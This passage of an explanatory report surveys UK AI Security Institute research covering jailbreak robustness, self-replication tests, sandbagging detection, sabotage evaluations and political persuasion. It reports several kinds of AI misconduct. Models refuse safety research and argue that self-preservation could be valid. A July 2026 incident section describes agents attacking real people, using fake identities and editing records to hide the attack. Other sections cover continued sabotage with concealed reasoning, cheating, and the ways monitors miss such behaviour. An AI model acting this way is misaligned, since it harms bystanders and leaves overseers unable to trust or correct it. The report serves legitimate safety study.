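The last row is perhaps the most important for anyone reading a developer's safety claims. A company may truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day that users post other harmful answers from the same model. Davies thinks this is one reason company reports and social media give such different impressions.

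Part of the difference is that developers may build a monitoring program for only one topic, which leaves the others to the model's own refusals. The topic also affects how strict the program can be. The AI Security Institute suggests that a topic with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Cybersecurity is hard to defend because the person asking how to exploit a flaw may be responsible for fixing it.

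Safeguard coverage was uneven even within a topic. The institute found that models sometimes answered harmful requests without a jailbreak.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring program, and the developer cannot repair copies people already have. The summary published with Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If the comparison was with the closed model that took five hours, an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes. That estimate fits the institute's finding that open-weight models took about as long to attack as the less well-defended closed models.

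Despite the similar times, a weakly protected closed model differs from an open-weight one in an important way, because its developer can still add protections later. Filtering the training data does not make up for this in open-weight models, since a little further training can undo its effect.

### Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

Davies recalled that when he entered the field, people expected more capable models to be harder to trick, because they might be better at recognising harmful requests. The institute tested this idea with data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked models in many situations.

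The institute measured how often a selection of the attacks succeeded against each model, across several kinds of harmful request. It then compared these success rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

The square root of 0.097 gives a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Davies described the trend as positive but not dramatic. It would take about 40 models to distinguish a correlation of 0.31 from zero at the usual threshold for statistical significance. AISI reported that its red-teaming of agents with Gray Swan had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, but the number of models matters more for this calculation than the number of attacks.

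The weak link could exist because companies with the most capable models also spend more on safeguards, rather than because capability itself protects a model. GPQA is also an imperfect measure, as Davies acknowledged. It tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, and a model could improve at both without becoming better at recognising manipulation.

The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. The competition data alone can't establish this, because they don't measure effort. The gap between topics is better evidence, because general capability can't explain why the same model takes 10 minutes to jailbreak on one subject and five hours on another. The institute also warned that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the program that monitors it hasn't improved as well.

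### Results from 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model may not remain a good measure of how well it is protected.

Most of the other results from that year concern cyber misuse. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the seven hours needed for the best-defended model in the 2025 biology comparison. It suggests that at least one company had by then put serious work into its cyber protections, although one newspaper figure on a different topic is weak evidence of the overall trend.

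OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a fuller account. The institute tested the model's safeguards in several rounds and reported the jailbreaks it found so that OpenAI could strengthen the system before the next round. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

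The institute again had more help than an ordinary attacker. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the monitoring program, and it learned immediately how the system had classified each attempt. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's own search for attacks shows why blocking the known ones is not enough. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks automatically, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made improvements. That result covers only the one attack, and the institute's team still found others.

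The system card also reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult examples of dangerous activity in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but the gap is consistent with the institute's finding that biology is better defended.

Large differences between developers remained. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under the same conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. If FAR.AI is right that these defences would be enough, the weaker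 models are behind because their developers have not adopted known protections.

GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards withstood FAR.AI's tests but not the institute's. The institute had inside information, and OpenAI had worked to block the attacks the institute reported before launch. Both results can be true if a well-informed expert can break a system that withstands an attacker with a limited budget. They also show that the outcome of a test depends on who attacks the model and what information and resources they have.

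In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported another improvement. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

An attacker who can try repeatedly would succeed more often against both models. If each try were independent, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once on 93% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% of requests to GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't estimate how often a real attack would work, because OpenAI also runs separate programs that can block an answer and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. But a fixed set of tests can't show how a model would respond to a new attack designed for it.

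### How much harm a jailbreak makes possible

A model can comply with a harmful request without helping anyone do harm. The same article in The Star describes a model that eventually gave the testers a recipe for a lethal mixture. A grader that measures only compliance would count this as a successful attack even if the recipe did not work. The institute similarly warned about its 40-fold comparison that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

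The institute's accuracy checks in 2024 and 2025 largely answer the first part of this objection. OpenAI's CyberGym test also showed that a jailbreak can leave nearly all of a model's ability intact. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

In the Active Site trial, novices had access to models without the usual blocking programs and still gained no clear advantage on the core laboratory tasks. So jailbreaking a model of that period would probably not have been enough to get most beginners through the laboratory work. The result is less reassuring about newer models or people who already have laboratory skills.

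The objection is weaker for cyber-attacks, because an agent can do much of the work itself. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw and builds a working exploit, the user doesn't need to understand every step. The institute's results on GPT-5.6 are therefore more worrying than a similar number of harmful answers to single questions would be.

Real attackers also risk account bans, which the times do not reflect. Someone who spends hours sending suspicious requests may lose their account before finding a jailbreak, but OpenAI turned off some of its enforcement for the institute's tests. Bans may stop a casual user, but a well-organised group could try to spread its attempts over many accounts. The published tests do not measure how well companies would detect this.

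Safeguards can be useful even if they only delay misuse. Open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with closed models on cyber tasks, so good safeguards on closed models might keep a dangerous cyber ability from most attackers for that long. They cannot keep it from an expert who is willing to spend a day looking for a way past them.

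## Tests of whether models could copy themselves, hide their abilities or disobey

Besides misuse, the institute studies loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it. By mid-2025 the best models had shown, in simplified tests, many of the separate skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers. The institute also looked for models deliberately underperforming or sabotaging safety research, and found no unprompted cases. But models can often tell a test from real work, so these results are weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

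### Breaking self-replication into parts

A model that copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be hard to switch off. Testing for this ability as a whole would require a realistic copy of the security systems that a model would have to get past, and these are complex. The institute instead used a form of fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to trace an accident back to everything that must go wrong first. AISI's *RepliBench* describes the four abilities that this analysis produced:

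- obtaining the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the model, from a protected computer
- obtaining computing power, or the money to pay for it
- copying itself onto the new machines and running there
- staying there, by keeping access to the machines and avoiding human control

RepliBench tests these abilities with 20 evaluations, each made up of several tasks. The post gives the total as 65 tasks in its text but 86 in a figure caption. In one evaluation, the agent has to open an account with a cloud computing company. In another, it has to set up working copies of itself across a network, and each copy must be able to do the same. The tests run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

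This approach works well for showing that a model can't replicate, because if every part is necessary, a model that fails at one can't do the whole. Success on every part doesn't prove that the model can replicate, since in a real attempt it would have to do them all in sequence without anyone noticing.

The argument also depends on whether every part is necessary. An open-weight model would not need to steal its own weights, and a human accomplice could pass an identity check on a model's behalf.

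### How well models did on RepliBench

The institute first tested seven frontier models. The best model scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. A task counted as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. This is a sensible measure for steps an agent can retry without being noticed, but too generous for steps where one failure would get it caught.

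The AI Security Institute's Trends Report used a subset of 11 evaluations, which still tested whether models could obtain weights and computing power, copy themselves and keep the copies running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The report's scores are generally averages over ten attempts, so they are not comparable with those from the earlier, full set of evaluations.

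A model must succeed in all four areas to replicate itself, so an average of 60% does not mean it is 60% of the way there. A model that always succeeded in three equally weighted areas and always failed in the fourth would average 75% but still couldn't replicate itself. The actual results were similarly uneven in the third quarter of 2025, when the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

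Models failed some tasks even in the early stages. In the first round of tests, they persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but all failed the test that required passing a financial company's identity check. AISI expected models to pass it soon as image generation improved.

The tasks were also simpler than the real actions they represent. AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to without instructions.

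As of late October 2026, the post index on AISI's website listed no newer RepliBench results. The 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do, since models have improved greatly at long software tasks and network attacks. But without new scores, it is unclear whether they have overcome their weakness in the later stages.

### Whether models hide what they can do

Some RepliBench failures may have had little to do with ability, so the scores could make models look less capable than they are. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

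Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbagged successfully might hide a dangerous ability, and its developer might then release the model without the safeguards it needed.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. Research that the AI Security Institute cites found that they could do badly on dangerous tasks while doing well on harmless ones. The institute's own tests confirmed that models could do this subtly, and that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could do it.

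The institute has tried two kinds of sandbagging detector. One is a monitor, an AI model that reads the tested model's answers and written reasoning. The other is a deception probe, which checks the tested model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. On small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model that used tools for a more complex task. The institute suggested that the detectors, especially the monitor, may confuse sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

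The institute ran an automated reader over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests to look for models that sandbagged without being asked to. It found no written reasoning in which a model stated an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

Finding no cases in 2,700 transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.11% (3 / 2,700) with 95% confidence, if the transcripts were independent and the reader missed no cases. If the reader caught only half of the cases, the limit would be 0.22%. Both limits apply only to stated intentions, because this search would not find a model that deliberately underperformed without writing that it meant to.

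The institute's later work on cheating shows that this is a practical problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admitted to cheating and did not flag it in their reasoning. Sandbagging, which lowers a score instead of raising it, can also happen without a written plan. AISI treated its counts of cheating as lower limits because its automated monitor might have missed some cases.

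### Whether models would sabotage safety research

In the institute's main tests of disobedience, a model acts as a research assistant at an AI company. It has to help with research that would change or monitor an AI model's behaviour, and it could sabotage the work by quietly doing it badly. AI companies already use models for research, so such sabotage could make later models less safe.

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported the first results in November 2025, for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described the work in full and added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

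A second AI model ran each scenario, writing the user's messages and inventing the results when the tested model used a tool. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the kind of work, whether the tested model worked alone or with a user, and whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one. In some scenarios the aim was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, which might give the tested model a reason to object.

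The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small number of cases, but human reviewers checked a subset and judged every case they checked to be a false alarm. In most of these, the model's choice wasn't the best one, but it had given reasonable grounds for it.

The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Sometimes the models objected to the aim of the research, for instance by arguing that a model's self-preservation could be valid. They also objected to helping to train themselves without proper human approval. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format text that described the scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see it, but it can still hinder safety work.

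In April 2026 the institute published a larger test of four newer models: early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of them sabotaged the research unprompted in any of the 297 scenarios. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with it.

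The institute also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. The researchers used another model to produce realistic examples of sabotage, cut them off partway through, and gave them to the tested model as if they were its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6, and 0% for Opus 4.7.

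Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its reasoning differed from what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know why.

These results are worse than those of the unprompted tests, but the situation is more artificial. A model that never starts sabotage would be in it only if it took over another model's work or if someone had tampered with the record. Such a handover could happen in a company where several models share a project, so the result matters for how companies pass work between models. AISI said it was unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

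### What makes misbehaviour more likely

A model that deletes a message about its own replacement might be protecting itself, or it might have misunderstood its instructions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such explanations for misbehaviour by changing one feature of a situation at a time. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings, with more than 600,000 runs in total.

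The researchers studied "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that break norms or go against what people intended. In one setting, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. The researchers varied 12 features. They called six of them strategic because these would matter to a model pursuing its own goals. Examples include a threat to replace the model and a claim that people would review its actions. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misbehaving.

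They estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b sets the starting rate for a particular model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving a model a goal added about 0.41 to the sum, as did suggesting that people's goals conflicted with the model's own. Adding 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%.

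To compare the two groups of features, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group improved the regression's fit to the data:

strategic share = (A + (C − B)) / 2C

A is the improvement from the strategic features alone, B from the others alone, and C from all 12 together. The formula averages what the strategic features explain by themselves and what they add to the others. The share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. The exact figure means little because a different choice of features could have given a different split.

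AISI said in its post that the results supported the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflected genuine misalignment, meaning that a model's aims differed from its users'. The paper was more cautious, with good reason. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in a setting where the user asked for an email opposing a purchase. The models often asked for clarification when they should have sent the email, which could be a sensible response to a tense situation. The models also behaved much the same whether or not an action would achieve anything, which is some evidence that they weren't strongly focused on results. But the clues about whether it would were subtle, and the models may have missed them.

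The study can't show how common misbehaviour is in ordinary use. The researchers typically saw none in their first versions of the settings, so they changed the settings until some appeared. They tested these changes on random combinations of features and models, which makes the comparisons fairer but doesn't make the settings more typical.

### Why models that suspect a test are a problem

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would get the same test results as one that always behaves well. Researchers call this suspicion "evaluation awareness", and it makes every reassuring result from the sabotage tests weaker evidence that a model would behave well in real use.

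One way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test. Souly and colleagues found these rates in their scenarios:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. The rates are hard to interpret even for the Claude models, because they include passing mentions, after which a model often carried on as if the situation were real, and leave out any suspicion a model did not express.

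The researchers also asked models directly which of two transcripts came from a test. The real transcripts were records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the test transcripts came from recreating the same kinds of everyday task in the simulation. The best model picked out the simulated version only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation itself was fairly convincing.

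The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. All four models in the April 2026 tests could reliably tell them from real work when asked. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if real work looks the same, because models would then be just as suspicious of real work. This argument is fair for tasks that companies already give to models, but many of the situations that most worry researchers have not yet arisen in real use.

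Evaluation awareness can also make alarming results less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that contrived settings may lead a model to play a role, so it might misbehave in a test but not in real work.

The sabotage tests also cover only research scenarios, so finding no sabotage in them does not show that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July 2026, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found similar behaviour in simulated cyber tests.

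Tests before release can't establish how a model will behave afterwards, so developers also need to monitor it in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

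## The 2026 incident in which agents under test acted against real people

In July 2026, agents taking one of the institute's cyber tests acted against uninvolved people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. The attack failed, and the institute found no resulting harm, but its staff had not expected agents to go so far.

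### The test and what the agents did

The test compared a new cyber range with an older one. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using agents based on seven models, which had to find a protected piece of data. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed it to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

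Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the intended limits of the test in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs. The institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target relies on so that the target installs the malicious code itself. Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

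The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several of the attempts had nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance had stopped them when no technical barrier would have.

One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The runs were therefore not independent, and the figure of nine out of 43 may overstate how often Mythos 5 would have gone beyond the limits without that help.

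### How the institute found out and whom it told

On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found the malicious code change, stopped every run within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The institute told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. Together they removed what the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties and published its incident report on 4 August.

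AISI stressed that no agent had escaped from the test environment, since the agents used internet access that AISI had given them. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the technical report says that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This only partly explains their behaviour, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had the instructions needed for the intended solution.

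### Why Mythos 5 attacked

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the test's designers had made them up. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was a reasonable mistake.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long task, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 statements. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed such an attack.

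With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the test's limits. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

"Continued the attack" includes preparing for one, so these figures don't mean that Mythos 5 delivered malicious code every time. The experiment also began after the model had chosen its plan, so it can't show how often Mythos 5 would choose such a plan.

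Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm a real person. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

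Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the test because responsible test designers would never make agents attack a stranger, an argument that assumes the designers intended the attack.

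Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. They noted that all the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and that Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

The first point is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real, so a model that said so had good evidence available and little need for bad arguments. A fairer test would include some simulated maintainers, to see whether the model also made bad arguments that they were real. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although it had found nothing to support this.

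The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was poor, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day, 23 October. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company called the model's behaviour severe. Anthropic had already found that, in another incident involving Mythos 5, one of its monitors would probably have missed the model's behaviour because its faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

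### How often models do this in simulations

The July incident shows that agents can attack real people during a test without anyone telling them to. It doesn't establish how often they would do so elsewhere, because it involved a few connected runs under unusual conditions. In a simulation, researchers can repeat a similar situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time without putting anyone at risk.

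The institute tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave it cybersecurity challenges in 100 scenarios, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. As in the institute's sabotage tests, a second AI model simulated the result of every action. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios.

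Järviniemi and colleagues later used the same type of evaluation to compare eight models:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if those runs had continued.

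The newer Claude models mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the test's limits. But they also suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they would misbehave. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The improvement after Mythos 5 could therefore mean that the newer models behave better or that they are better at recognising this kind of test.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included statements that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour concerning because the attacks broke the rules of the challenge even if the targets were simulated. The model also sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

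Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack. The model then tried to deliver malicious code in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. This suggests that better instructions might have prevented some of the behaviour in July, but a failure rate of 8% is still too high for testers to rely on instructions alone.

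In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is compatible with the institute's finding, because the institute tested only one kind of violation, and a model can commit that kind more often while committing fewer violations overall.

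The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke attacks, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use. Even in the July test, Mythos 5 went outside the limits in only 21% of its runs, whereas it reached the final stage of an attack in 60% of simulated runs. The simulations are more useful for comparing models and for finding which changes to a test make attacks less likely.

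### Similar incidents at other organisations

The institute's report was one of several that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes incidents that the institute and another testing organisation disclosed on the same day. Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

Anthropic gave the most information about how widely it had searched. Its paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

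Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one in 47,000, compared with 10 in 122 at the institute. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of Anthropic's agents may never have gone online and the company missed the fourth case in its first search. But the gap is a good reason not to apply the institute's rate to other tests.

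Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, warned against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and institute incidents as the same problem, because they resulted from different failures of control. Anthropic's partner needed to make sure its tests were really offline. The institute had chosen to put its agents online, so it needed to limit what they could do there and watch them.

### Criticism of the institute and its response

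In its report, the institute blamed some of its own decisions for the incidents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were a stunt to show off the developers' new models, which some commentators wondered about, according to Out-Law. The institute also admitted, in a passage that Willison quoted on his blog, that it did not know to what extent Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people.

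The institute also had some warning that agents might break the rules. In April, it described how an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The institute responded that open internet access and disabled classifiers were common practice, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test.

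The need for realism explains why the agents had some internet access, but not why they had so much. The institute said it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access and chose not to here.

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and tighter controls would limit what agents could reach. New monitoring would be able to flag or block an agent's actions during a test. The institute would also design tests assuming that a capable model might try to exceed its limits, and check that agents could solve each test in the intended way.

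On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI described this as the first phase. It was also sharing the transcripts of the July incident with METR for an independent review.

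## Experiments on political persuasion and political knowledge

The institute has studied AI persuasion in controlled experiments that paid people to discuss politics with models instructed to change their minds. In its largest study, conversations of about nine minutes moved people's views by roughly nine points on average on a 100-point scale. In a companion study, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

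### How the institute measured persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the larger study in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in the journal *Science* on 4 December 2025. They ran three experiments with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments covered 19 models, 707 political positions and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The published total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, as participants used only 42,357 separate accounts.

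Each participant rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for an assigned position, and rated their agreement again. They could leave after two rounds and still receive their fee, but on average they stayed for seven. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. If the control group finishes at 50 and the AI group at 59, the effect is nine percentage points. Everyone in the AI group may have moved by nine points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 45. A nine-point effect therefore doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 29 dislikes the policy less but still opposes it.

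Conversation was more persuasive than reading. People who read a 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 shifted their views by 6.9 points, and those who talked with the model shifted theirs by 3.6 points more.

### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers varied several features of the models and conversations, which they called levers. These are the average gains in percentage points, on top of effects of roughly seven to 11 points:

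| What changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in basic training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Model scale, in the first row, means the computing power that went into a model's basic training. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results for 17 models:

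gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train the smaller and the larger model. A tenfold increase adds 1.59 points, and a hundredfold increase adds about 3.2. The trend was clear among open-weight models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had prepared, it was too weak to distinguish from no trend.

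The best evidence that later training can matter more than scale comes from two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart. The researchers believed both versions were the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the formula, a developer would need about 160 times (10^(3.5/1.59)) as much computing power to get the same gain from scale alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

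The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no reliable gain. Using a reward model worked better. This second AI model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

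In a 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, this method raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied on a large model.

The method raised persuasiveness much less in companies' own models, and in one of the two experiments it had no effect on them. The researchers suspected that these models' replies were too alike to give the method much to choose from. The 51% gain from training reported in the paper's abstract is a best case. The average gain was about 32% for the open-weight models (2.32 / 7.3) and 6% for the companies' models (0.63 / 9.8). For the most capable models, the claim that training matters more than scale therefore depends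 mostly on the GPT-4o comparison.

### Facts persuaded better than personal appeals

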